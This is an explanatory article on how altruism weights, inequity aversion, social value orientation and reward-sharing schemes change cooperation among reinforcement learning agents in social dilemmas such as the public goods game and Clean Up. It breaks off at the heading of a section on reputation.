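# Altruism, reputation and imitated punishment as incentives for cooperation among reinforcement learning agents

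## Why learning agents fail to cooperate, and what changing their rewards does

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share a world, and each agent's reward also depends on what the others do. Some of these worlds contain a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if they all do so. Overfishing is the standard human example. Agents that learn only from their own rewards tend to do badly in social dilemmas.

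Altruism, reputation and imitated punishment are remedies that change an agent's reward but leave its learning method the same. Whether changing the reward is enough depends on why ordinary agents fail to cooperate, which one line of arithmetic can show in the simplest case.

### Learning side by side

An agent's policy gives the probability of each available action for anything the agent might observe. Learning changes the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. Most algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent usually observes only part of its environment. In a grid world, it sees only the squares around it, so it may have no information about what an agent on the far side of the map is doing.

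The usual model of such a world is the Markov game. At each step every agent picks an action, and the current state and all the actions together determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, describe it as a combination of a decision problem, in which one player moves through many states, and a matrix game, in which several players meet in a single state.

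The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own algorithm on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) point out in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that if independent learners settle on fixed behaviour, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Such an equilibrium is stable, but it can still be bad for every agent.

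Independent learning also has a technical problem called non-stationarity, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) discusses. Every time one agent improves, the environment changes for all the others, which makes training slower and less steady. But this is not the underlying cause of failed cooperation in social dilemmas, where the agents may converge smoothly to an outcome that none of them would want.

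### The five-player public goods game

Take five agents. Each holds 1 unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. The game triples the pot and splits it equally among all five, contributors or not. If c is 1 for an agent that contributes and 0 for one that keeps, an agent's reward is

1 − c + (3/5) × (number of contributors, itself included).

The numbers come out as follows.

| Other agents contributing | Reward for contributing | Reward for keeping |
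|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

If all five agents contribute, each gets 3. If none does, each gets 1. A lone free rider, an agent that enjoys the shared benefit without contributing to it, gets 3.4 while the other four get 2.4. The gap between the two columns is 0.4 in every row because a contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back 0.6, its fifth of the 3 units its contribution produces. The other 2.4 units go to the rest of the group, so each contribution raises the group's total by 2 units even though the contributor loses 0.4.

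The same conflict arises for any multiplier M and group size n with 1 < M < n. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) give this condition for the general game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. An individual's incentive to contribute depends on the ratio M/n, which *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) calls the "reduced synergy factor". Here it is 0.6. If it were above 1, each agent would get back more than it contributed, and there would be no dilemma.

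Suppose each learning agent contributes with its own probability p. Its expected reward is then 1 − p plus 0.6 times the sum of all five probabilities. The slope of that reward in the agent's own p is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, whatever the other four agents do. A learner that follows this slope, as policy-gradient methods do, therefore lowers its p until it reaches zero. If all five agents start at p = 0.5, each one's average reward falls from 2 per round to 1, even though each has followed the slope of its own reward correctly.

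Falling rewards do not stop the decline in cooperation. The other four agents' choices can change an agent's reward by as much as 2.4, but contributing its own unit lowers that reward by 0.4. So even in a bad round, an agent that kept its unit would have earned less by contributing.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach the same result more formally in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. They show that in the plain public goods game, universal defection is the only equilibrium in which every agent's action is its best response. They also identify some exceptions. For example, in a two-player game where a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b, learners that rarely try random actions can stay close to cooperation because their estimates are biased. This effect disappears once the exploration rate exceeds 1 − √(c/b).

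Cooperation can also be a stable outcome for selfish learners when the same two players meet repeatedly and remember the last round, provided γ is high enough. The same is true when defection makes the environment worse. For a public goods game whose multiplier is r_A in good times and r_B in bad times, Geng and colleagues find that steady cooperation among k players requires k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B). With five players and multipliers of 4 and 2, any γ above 0.5 is enough. With the running example's multiplier of 3 in good times, no bad-times multiplier above 1 can meet this condition. Selfish learning can therefore produce cooperation only where defection lowers future rewards enough, and the learners still have to find the cooperative equilibrium.

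### Three simulated worlds

In the public goods game, an agent makes a single choice, and the rules define which option is cooperative. Agents in a sequential social dilemma instead act over many steps in a simulated world, where cooperation is a course of behaviour. An agent has to learn to move around that world before it can learn to free-ride.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, test whether such a world contains a dilemma by sorting policies into cooperating and defecting ones and comparing their average payoffs in mixed groups. Agents must earn more when all cooperate than when all defect, and more than a cooperator exploited by defectors. Defecting must also earn more than cooperating, either when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). The public goods game meets both of these last conditions,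 since defecting earns 1.0 and cooperating 0.6 at the top of the table, and 3.4 and 3.0 at the bottom.

Researchers studying public goods problems most often use a world called **Clean Up**. A group of agents, typically five, shares a map with an orchard and a river. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. As pollution builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly throughout the orchard. Agents can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do it. In the version McKee and colleagues used to train their agents, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and apples stop growing once pollution covers 32% of the river. Agents in this version can also fine one another. The agent imposing the fine loses 1, and its target loses 50.

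Clean Up differs somewhat from the public goods game. McKee and colleagues also had human groups play it, with somewhat different settings. People who did little cleaning while the other four cleaned collected 466 apples on average, against 372 each in groups where everyone cleaned, so greed gave people a clear reason not to clean. Fear of being the only cleaner gave them no such reason, because a lone cleaner collected 150 apples, more than the 110 that people got in groups where nobody did much cleaning.

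Selfish learning agents do much worse than these people did. In *SocialJax*, a suite of fast simulations, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained independent learners in their own version of Clean Up, where at least three agents must cooperate before apples grow. The group's return was 0 when each agent learned from its own reward, and reached about 1,780 at the best setting when agents received part of one another's rewards. The temptation to free-ride partly explains the zero, but Hughes and colleagues also stress that agents have trouble linking cleaning to its reward. Cleaning takes time now, while the apples come later and somewhere else, and another agent may eat them. A learner has to connect cleaning with the apples before it can discover that a clean river is worth having.

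**The Coin Game** has two players, each with a colour, and coins of both colours that appear on a small grid. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour also makes that player lose 2. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, found that selfish training ends with both players picking up every coin they can reach. For every two coins a player picks up, it earns 2 points, but its partner meanwhile picks up two coins, one of them in the first player's colour, so the first player loses 2 points. Pairs of selfishly trained agents averaged 2 points each per game, while pairs that had learned from the sum of both players' rewards averaged 68. In Guo and colleagues' version, the returns were 39 for selfish learners and 164 for learners with a common reward.

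In Peysakhovich and Lerer's sequential stag hunt, two agents share a five-by-five grid with two plants and a stag. A plant is worth 1 to whoever reaches it. If both agents step on the stag together, each gets 5, but an agent that steps on it alone receives a penalty. The stag moves towards the nearer agent. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, since neither agent gains by deserting the hunt if the other cooperates. The game therefore fails Lerer and Peysakhovich's stricter definition of a dilemma, which requires that no cooperative policies form an equilibrium, but it meets Hughes and colleagues' definition, only because of fear.

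In the Coin Game, a designer must make cooperation rewarding and keep it rewarding, whereas in the stag hunt the designer only has to get the agents to the good equilibrium, which is still hard. In a one-shot version where each agent receives 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −2 for hunting alone, hunting is worthwhile only if the partner also hunts at least three-quarters of the time. In the grid version, untrained agents move haphazardly, and when the stag catches one of them alone, that agent learns to avoid stags.

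### What adding to the reward can change

Reward shaping means changing the reward an agent learns from in order to change what it learns. In the usual form, the agent learns from a sum:

learning reward = environment reward + added reward.

The environment reward is what the task gives, such as 1 per apple. The designer supplies the added reward, which papers often call intrinsic reward or pseudoreward.

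Reward shaping began as a way to speed up learning. If a football-playing agent earns reward only when someone scores, it may wander for a very long time before it learns anything, so the designer adds small rewards for progress. But the agent may learn to collect these rewards instead of scoring. An agent that is rewarded for every step towards a goal, and not penalized for steps away from it, can keep earning reward by walking in circles.

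Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to s′ adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential works like height on a hill, where the agent gives back on the way down what it gained by climbing. When the added rewards are discounted and summed over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ of the starting state remains. No action can affect that term, so the agent's best policy does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, an added reward of any other form may change which policies are best.

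Their result concerned a single agent. Lu and colleagues extended it to Markov games with any number of players and showed that potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium and creates no new ones. It can therefore be used to speed up training without changing the game's equilibria, but it cannot end a social dilemma. In the public goods game, it would add the same constant to an agent's reward whether the agent contributed or kept, so the gap of 0.4 would remain. It could at most steer learners between existing equilibria, which might help in a stag hunt.

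The following designs are meant to change behaviour, so they cannot be of this kind. An agent with **altruism** learns from a mixture of its own reward and the group's mean reward, and the altruism weight w sets the mean reward's share. An agent with a **reputation** reward gains or loses reward depending on how its record of contributing compares with the group's. In related designs, the record is public and partners act on it. An agent built on the **Classifier Norm Model** (CNM) learns to predict which behaviour its group punishes, and receives added reward for punishing the same behaviour.

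Giving up the guarantee of Ng and colleagues is not enough to produce cooperation. In the public goods game, a bonus of 0.3 for contributing is not potential-based, but it changes nothing because agents still earn 0.1 more by keeping than by contributing. A bonus of 0.5 reverses the choice. No theorem shows that an added reward large enough to change agents' behaviour will lead to behaviour that is good for the group, so this has to be tested by experiment.

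### Keeping score

The learning reward cannot be used to measure success, because the designer can make it as large as they like. If all five agents receive a bonus of 10 for keeping their units, each will learn to keep them and will collect 11 per round, only 1 of which comes from the game. Experimenters therefore score a group by its collective return, which is the sum of all agents' environment rewards over an episode, excluding any added reward. A round of the public goods game scores 15 if everyone contributes, 13 with one free rider and 5 if nobody contributes, whatever rewards the agents were learning from. Designs with very different added rewards can thus be compared on the same scale.

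McKee and colleagues also checked that their agents were not getting most of their reward from the added term, and found that it was significantly smaller than the environment reward. This check was easy to pass because their reputation term can never be positive.

The collective return includes the losses from punishment, because fines are part of the environment's rewards. Each fine in McKee and colleagues' training version of Clean Up lowers the return by 51, so the group has to grow 51 extra apples to make up for it. The total doesn't show who does the work, however. Two agents who clean all day while three others eat may produce the same total as five who take turns. Hughes and colleagues therefore report equality alongside the return, and Guo and colleagues count cooperative acts directly, such as tiles of river cleaned. Such counts can also mislead. In an apple-harvesting world where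 restraint keeps the trees productive, Guo and colleagues measured cooperation by the number of apples left unpicked, and strongly altruistic agents could score well by leaving so many for one another that the group ate less.

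## Altruism as a share in other agents' rewards

The most direct way to make an agent work for its group is to give it a stake in what the group earns. An agent with altruism weight w learns from

(1 − w) × own reward + w × group mean reward,

where both are environment rewards. At w = 0 the agent is selfish. At w = 1 it learns only from the group mean, and if every agent has this weight, they all learn from the same number. No reward changes hands. The designer simply adds w times the gap between the group mean and the agent's own reward, so an agent that earns more than average loses some learning reward and one that earns less gains some. To compute this, the agent or its trainer has to know what the others earn.

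### How much altruism is enough

In the five-player public goods game, contributing costs an agent 0.4 and adds 2 to the group's total, which is 0.4 on the mean. It therefore changes the agent's learning reward by

−0.4 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.8w − 0.4.

The net gain from contributing is zero at w = 1/2 and positive above it. It does not depend on how many others contribute, so an agent with w = 0.6 does better by contributing whether all four of the others contribute or none does. If every agent has w above 1/2, the only equilibrium is for all of them to contribute.

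With ten players and the same multiplier of 3, a contributor gets back only 0.3 of its unit. It loses 0.7 and raises the mean by 0.2, so contributing is worthwhile only when w exceeds 7/9, about 0.78. For n players and a multiplier M, the threshold is (n − M)/(n − 1), which reaches 0.98 for 100 players and a multiplier of 3. The threshold rises because each player gets back less per unit, not because the group is larger. If the multiplier doubles to 6 along with the group, each player again gets back 0.6 per unit, and the threshold for ten players is 4/9, slightly lower than for five.

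These numbers can be derived more simply from the weight an agent puts on its own reward. The mean includes that reward, so with five players and w = 1/2, the agent's own reward has a weight of 0.6 in its learning reward and each of the other four players' rewards has a weight of 0.1. Contributing one unit gives every player 0.6, which adds 0.6 to the agent's learning reward whatever the weights, because they sum to 1. Giving up the unit subtracts only the weight on its own reward. The agent therefore contributes when that weight is below 0.6, or in general below M/n. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) start from this weight for agents that actually transfer rewards to one another, and ask how much of its own reward each can keep while cooperation is still its best choice.

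Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, gave a general definition of the threshold. They add to every player's payoff some multiple of the sum of all payoffs. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest multiple at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium. It can be calculated from the changes of action that would benefit a single player at the best outcome. The level is the largest ratio of that player's gain to the loss in the group's total. If there are several best outcomes, the lowest of their values counts. In the running example, a defector gains 0.4 and the group loses 2, so the level is 0.2. For ten players it is 0.35. With *n* players, a level of *a* corresponds to an altruism weight of *an*/(1 + *an*), which gives the earlier values of 1/2 and 7/9.

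By this measure, cooperation is not always harder to achieve in larger groups. In Apt and Schäfer's many-player prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator loses c and every other player gains b. The selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which falls as the group grows because each new member also benefits from cooperation. With b = 2 and c = 1, the required w is 2/3 for two players and only 0.37 for ten.

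For some games the level is infinite. Suppose two players each take a share of a common resource, and each earns its share times the fraction left over. Their total earnings are highest, at 0.25, when they take half the resource between them. If each takes 0.25 and one then moves to 0.26, that player gains 0.0024 and the group loses 0.0001, so the ratio of gain to loss is 24. If the player moves only to 0.251, the ratio is 249. The ratio grows without limit as the deviation shrinks, so no share in the total earnings, however large, makes the exact optimum stable.

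An infinite selfishness level rules out reaching the optimum, but it is a poor indicator of how close a moderate weight can get. In the same game, two selfish players take two-thirds of the resource and earn 0.222 in total. With w = 0.5, they take 0.6 and earn 0.24, which closes more than half of the gap to the optimum.

A selfishness level of zero doesn't guarantee that selfish learners will cooperate. A stag hunt has a level of zero, since hunting together is already an equilibrium, yet selfish learners often fail to reach it.

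### One prosocial agent in a stag hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer asked whether altruism could get learners to the good equilibrium of a stag hunt, and whether changing only one of the two learners would help. Their prosocial agent puts a weight of 1 − α on its own reward and α on its partner's. They call an agent with α = 1/2 fully prosocial, which for two players is the same as w = 1.

Let both players get h if they hunt together and m if they both forage. A player that hunts alone gets g, and the forager it is paired with gets c. The game is a generalized stag hunt if h > c ≥ m > g. An agent should hunt if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability above

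p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

An agent that cares about its partner can be less sure that the partner will hunt and still choose to hunt. In the earlier one-shot example (2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging, −2 for hunting alone), the required probability falls from 75% for a selfish agent to 37.5% for a fully prosocial one. The prosocial agent also counts the partner's loss if it forages while the partner hunts.

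Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's α enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which learning leads to joint hunting. If just one player's α exceeds (m − g)/(c − g), joint hunting is the only stable outcome. In the example this threshold is 1, the value at which an agent ignores its own reward altogether, so a fully prosocial agent makes hunting more likely but does not guarantee it.

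A single prosocial agent can be enough because its partner is learning too. Suppose both agents start out 60% sure that the other will hunt. Two selfish agents would both forage, and each would become less confident as it saw the other forage. If one agent is prosocial, it hunts. Its partner forages at first but grows more confident each round, while the prosocial agent grows less confident. If the two beliefs change at the same speed, the partner passes 75% before the prosocial agent drops below 37.5%, after which both hunt. Under this assumption, to end up hunting, two selfish agents have to start above 75%, a mixed pair above about 56%, and two prosocial agents above 37.5%. The prosocial agent ends up with more environment reward for itself, so even a designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent has a reason to make it prosocial.

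In simulations of the one-shot game with policy-gradient learners, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted, but when all five agents were connected to one another, no single agent had much influence.

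Altruism had little effect in their weak-link game, even with five prosocial agents. Each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5, loses some reward for that effort, and receives a multiple of the lowest effort anyone made. An agent that raises its effort alone doesn't increase anyone's reward, so a share in the others' rewards gives it no incentive to do so.

In the grid worlds, the results depended heavily on what agents stumbled on early in training. In one, picking a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while picking a ripe one gives 2 points to both agents. Agents moving at random often hit ripe plants, so when one prosocial agent waited, the other easily learned to wait too. In the sequential stag hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference, because it too learned to avoid the stag after being caught alone. Two prosocial agents did better, since each then had a reason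 to come to the other's aid. In a version where the stag runs away, the agents never learned to hunt, because they hardly ever reached it together in random play.

All of this depends on the partner adapting. If the partner cannot learn to hunt, the prosocial agent would do better to be selfish. In a true social dilemma, a selfish partner may exploit the prosocial agent.

### Being paid for other agents' work

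Sharing rewards makes it harder for agents to work out which action led to which reward, which is known as the credit-assignment problem, so the thresholds alone are not a good enough reason to set w = 1 everywhere. Du and colleagues explain that with a single shared reward, an agent that did something useful and an agent that got in the way receive the same feedback, and neither can tell which of them earned it.

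In the public goods game at w = 1, each agent's learning reward is 1 plus 0.4 for every contributor, so its own contribution adds 0.4. If the other four agents contribute at random half the time, their choices make the reward vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 as well. That much noise is manageable, and the ratio is slightly better than for a selfish learner, whose own choice changes its reward by 0.4 while the others' choices make it vary with a standard deviation of 0.6.

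At w = 0.6, just above the threshold, contributing raises the learner's reward by only 0.08, while the others' choices vary it by 0.48. The noise is six times the signal, and a learner needs roughly 36 times as many rounds as at w = 1 to detect the benefit of contributing. A weight just above the threshold may therefore be useless in training.

Cooperation is hard to learn in large groups even at w = 1. With 100 agents and a multiplier of 3, contributing raises the reward an agent learns from by only 0.02, while that reward varies by about 0.1. Contributing would lower the agent's own reward by 0.97, which is much easier to detect.

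The problem is worse still in a simulated world, because agents see only part of the map. An agent at w = 1 in Clean Up receives reward whenever any agent eats an apple. If it is walking into a wall on the far side of the orchard at the time, its learning algorithm reinforces walking into the wall. Hughes and colleagues call this the spurious reward problem and note that it grows with the number of agents. A related failure is the lazy agent, which stops doing its part because the others earn the reward anyway.

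In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on the group's total reward in a stag-hunting world where an agent leaves the map as soon as it makes a catch. An agent that had left could no longer collect its share of later catches, so every agent had an incentive to stay while the others hunted. They put off hunting until the last few steps and often missed the chance to catch a stag together.

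### Groups with unequal concern for others

One remedy for the traps that identical altruists fall into is to make the agents less alike. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* using social value orientation, a term from social psychology for how a person prefers rewards to be split between themselves and others.

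They express the split between an agent's reward and the others' mean reward as an angle whose tangent is the others' mean divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent gets all the reward, at 45° its reward equals the others' mean, and at 90° the others get all the reward. Each agent has a target angle, and its learning reward is its environment reward minus a penalty proportional to the difference between the actual and target angles.

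A target angle is not quite an altruism weight, because the angle depends only on the ratio of others' rewards to the agent's own. An agent with a target of 45° incurs no penalty whether everyone has one apple or a hundred. An agent with a target of 0° loses reward under the formula when others earn anything, so it is not merely indifferent to them.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Clean Up or HarvestPatch. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches, and a patch never regrows once an agent eats its last apple. Twelve populations per game were uniform, with all agents given the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. Another 80 were mixed, with targets that varied by about 6° to 11° around a mean. The table gives average collective returns, along with equality scores that run from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

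| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up return | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists collected many apples but shared them very unevenly. Each agent aimed for the others to get everything, but some agents still had to eat the apples. Most of the population came to support the harvest while a few specialized in eating it, and agents kept these roles whichever group they were in. The mixed populations with a mean of 75° avoided this, and in Clean Up they also earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists.

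Median returns were higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up. McKee and colleagues credit the diversity, but the comparison covers mixed populations at five mean targets and uniform populations at only three, none of which was 75°. A target of 75° may simply be better than 90° because it leaves agents some incentive to earn reward themselves.

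The two kinds of population share only one mean, 45°, and there the differences between them are small compared with the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations, those with a wider spread of targets had slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but the spread had no clear effect in Clean Up. The experiment makes a good case for strong but incomplete altruism, and a weaker one for variety itself.

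In a mixed population, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and left to clean while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, and they kept further away from other agents, which stopped any one patch from becoming overcrowded.

Varied targets may also be useful for training. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that agents given different targets behave differently in several kinds of dilemma, and that an agent trained to respond to such a mixture copes better with unfamiliar partners in some situations.

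### Guilt and envy

An altruistic agent in the public goods game contributes even if nobody else does. Many people behave differently and mind being out of line with the group, in either direction. Hughes and colleagues built agents on a 1999 model of this attitude, called inequity aversion, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of n, agent i's learning reward is

r_i − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

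with both sums running over the other agents j. The α term takes away reward when others earn more than the agent, and the β term when they earn less. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt.

Guilt can sustain cooperation in the five-player public goods game. If the other four agents contribute, an agent that also contributes gets 3, like everyone else. If it keeps its unit, it gets 3.4 while the others get 2.4. Guilt over this advantage of 1 lowers its learning reward to 3.4 − β, so a guilt coefficient β of 0.4 is enough to remove the incentive to keep the unit.

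If nobody contributes, everyone has 1 and no one feels guilt. An agent that contributes alone drops to 0.6 while the others rise to 1.6, and envy subtracts a further α from its reward. Universal free riding therefore remains an equilibrium however large the guilt and envy coefficients are. When some but not all of the others contribute, the guilt coefficient needed to make an agent contribute depends on how many do, and envy raises it.

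| Other agents contributing | Guilt needed, no envy | Guilt needed, envy coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 3.10 |
| 0 | no amount | no amount |

In effect, guilt turns the public goods game into a stag hunt, with a good equilibrium in which agents cooperate and a bad one in which they free ride. A guilt coefficient of 0.4 keeps learners cooperating if they start that way, but learners that start out contributing half the time will slide into free riding. Without envy, those learners need a coefficient above 0.8 to move toward cooperation. With an altruism weight above 1/2, learners move toward cooperation wherever they start.

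To use the model in a simulated world, Hughes and colleagues had to account for the timing of rewards. Two agents that each eat an apple a minute are equal, but at any given step one may have just eaten and the other not. So each agent compares running totals, in which past rewards fade gradually, and it can see every other agent's total. Their best settings were α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β is much smaller than 0.4, but it applies repeatedly, since an agent is penalized for being one apple ahead at every step until the apple fades from its total. If the total kept 95% of its value from step to step, the penalties would add up to about 1.

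In Clean Up, groups of five guilty agents learned to have two members regularly clean large amounts of waste, and their collective return rose well above that of selfish agents. Envious agents did no better than selfish agents. According to Hughes and colleagues, a guilty agent learns to clean because its guilt shrinks when apples grow and the others eat them. An envious agent can fine those who are ahead of it, but the fines don't make cleaning attractive.

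In Harvest, the apple-gathering world where restraint keeps the trees productive, the effects of guilt and envy were reversed. Guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it, because who is ahead changes quickly and has little to do with who is overharvesting. Envy helped a great deal, and one envious agent in five could be enough. The envious agent fined those that raced ahead, who were also the ones stripping the trees, and they learned to hold back. However, the group lost a large part of its gains to fines.

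When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt term in Clean Up or the envy term in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that much of the gain comes from making learning easier. A selfish agent has to learn that taking too many apples will empty the orchard hundreds of steps later, while an inequity-averse agent, or a neighbour with a fining beam, supplies an immediate penalty.

Guilt also leads agents to share when they gain nothing by it. In a two-room world where one player starts with all the apples, guilty agents pressed a button that sent apples to the other room, though this could only reduce their own harvest. Guilt also makes agents easy to exploit, and in Clean Up most of the group had to be guilty for cooperation to last.

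### Altruism and fairness together

Altruism raises the total and guilt evens out the shares, so it is natural to try both at once. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, did so with a formula that economists use for combining goods. For two agents with positive returns it is

[a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ),

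where a is the weight on the agent's own return and ρ, which is at most 1, controls fairness. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, the smaller return counts for more. With equal weights, returns of 8 and 2 are worth 5 at ρ = 1, the same as 5 each. At ρ = 0.2 they are worth only 4.2, and with an extremely negative ρ hardly more than 2. The formula uses the rewards that follow an action instead of those already collected, so the agent does not have to wait for inequality to build up before it counts.

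The main test was Clean Up with two agents, made harder by a cleaning beam that failed half the time. After searching over settings, Wei and colleagues gave a weight of 0.3 to an agent's own return and 0.7 to the other's, with ρ = 0.2. They ran each method ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times in an episode. Both agents became cleaners in nine of the ten runs with the combined preference and in two with inequity aversion.

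With a shared mean reward (w = 1), one agent cleaned and the other ate in all ten runs. These pairs used the cleaning beam almost as much as the combined-preference pairs did, but they collected only 0.18 apples per step, compared with 0.31. Their equality score was 0.06, compared with 0.77.

When Wei and colleagues varied the two parameters separately, more altruism led to more cleaning, while more fairness divided the work more evenly but changed the total little. Fairness alone would therefore not have cleaned the river. Equality collapsed when altruism was so high that an agent's own return counted for very little.

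This is a mild version of the dilemma, though. Selfish pairs also produced one cleaner in every run, so a lone cleaner could evidently earn enough to make cleaning worthwhile. That is not true in the harsher five-agent versions. With the normal beam, the combined preference produced two cleaners in only six of ten runs. In a two-agent Harvest it again performed best, with 0.72 apples per step against 0.58 for shared reward and 0.43 for inequity aversion, but each figure comes from a single run.

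### Taking the guilt coefficient from people

All these designs have coefficients that somebody must choose, usually by trying many values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure one instead. They used records of 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and rated their happiness every few rounds. They defined guilt as the extra drop in a participant's happiness after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice, and estimated it at 1.118.

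Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. An agent that chose the lottery lost 1.118 times the amount by which its partner's payment fell short of the lottery's average. These agents took the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the 48.4% of the human participants. The rate was 10.1% for agents without guilt, 15.0% for agents with a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1.118, and 39.8% for agents with a coefficient of 1. Guilt lowered the group's average return from 22.7 to 18.4. Mehta and Shah accept this because they aim to match people's choices, not to maximize earnings.

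The match is less impressive than it looks. The standard error of the estimate is 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with ten times the estimated amount. The estimate is also in happiness points per event, but it serves as a multiplier on payments. Mehta and Shah trained each setting only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 39.8% and 45.9% is due to chance. Measuring social preferences instead of guessing them is sensible, but estimating a coefficient precisely would take far more data.

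### Paying according to contribution

A fixed weight treats a hard-working partner and an idle one alike. Kong and colleagues designed an agent, LASE, that gives away part of its reward at every step. How much it gives each of the other agents depends on what that agent has done for it. LASE also receives whatever the others choose to give. These gifts only transfer reward between agents, so the group's total stays the same.

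LASE sets the size of a gift to a partner in three steps, by estimating how much worse off the giving agent would have been if that partner had behaved as expected.

1. A learned value function estimates LASE's own future reward, given what it sees and what every agent has just done.
2. A second network guesses what the partner can see and predicts how likely it was to take each possible action. LASE averages its estimated reward over these possibilities while holding everyone else's action fixed.
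3. The partner's share is the first estimate minus this average, divided by the gap between the partner's best and worst possible actions. A negative result counts as zero. With n agents, no partner can get more than 1/(n − 1) of LASE's reward.

This addresses the credit-assignment problem directly, because it separates one partner's influence from everyone else's. As a side effect, the incentive to cooperate weakens as cooperation becomes routine. In a single round of a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the formula makes the gift for cooperating equal to one minus the probability that LASE gave to cooperation. The gift is therefore largest when LASE was sure its partner would defect, and falls to zero when it was sure its partner would cooperate. That may be why two LASE agents in the repeated game ended up cooperating about 93% of the time rather than always. Selfish learners in the same game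 ended up defecting.

In a four-agent version of Clean Up, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and picked no apples. The other three gave it more of their reward than they gave one another, which narrowed the gap in reward. Kong and colleagues report an equality score of 0.802, against 0.496 for agents trained on the group's total reward. The 0.802 must include gifts, because a group of four in which one member earns nothing cannot score above 0.75 on environment rewards alone. In the group trained on total reward, roughly two agents ate equally well and two got nothing, which would give a score of about 0.496.

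However, agents trained on the total reward earned a higher collective return than LASE in Clean Up, the Coin Game and a snow-clearing game, and a lower one only in the stag hunt where they had waited too long. LASE's fairness and its protection against idle partners somewhat reduced its collective return.

The protection seems to work. When Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent with three scripted partners, the agent gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that only ate. They then placed LASE among three selfish learners and compared it with an agent trained on the group's total reward. Both raised the group's earnings to a similar level, but the agent trained on the total did all the cleaning and earned nothing. LASE's gifts led one of the selfish learners to start cleaning, and LASE picked apples with the other two.

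## Reputation as a reward agents give themselves

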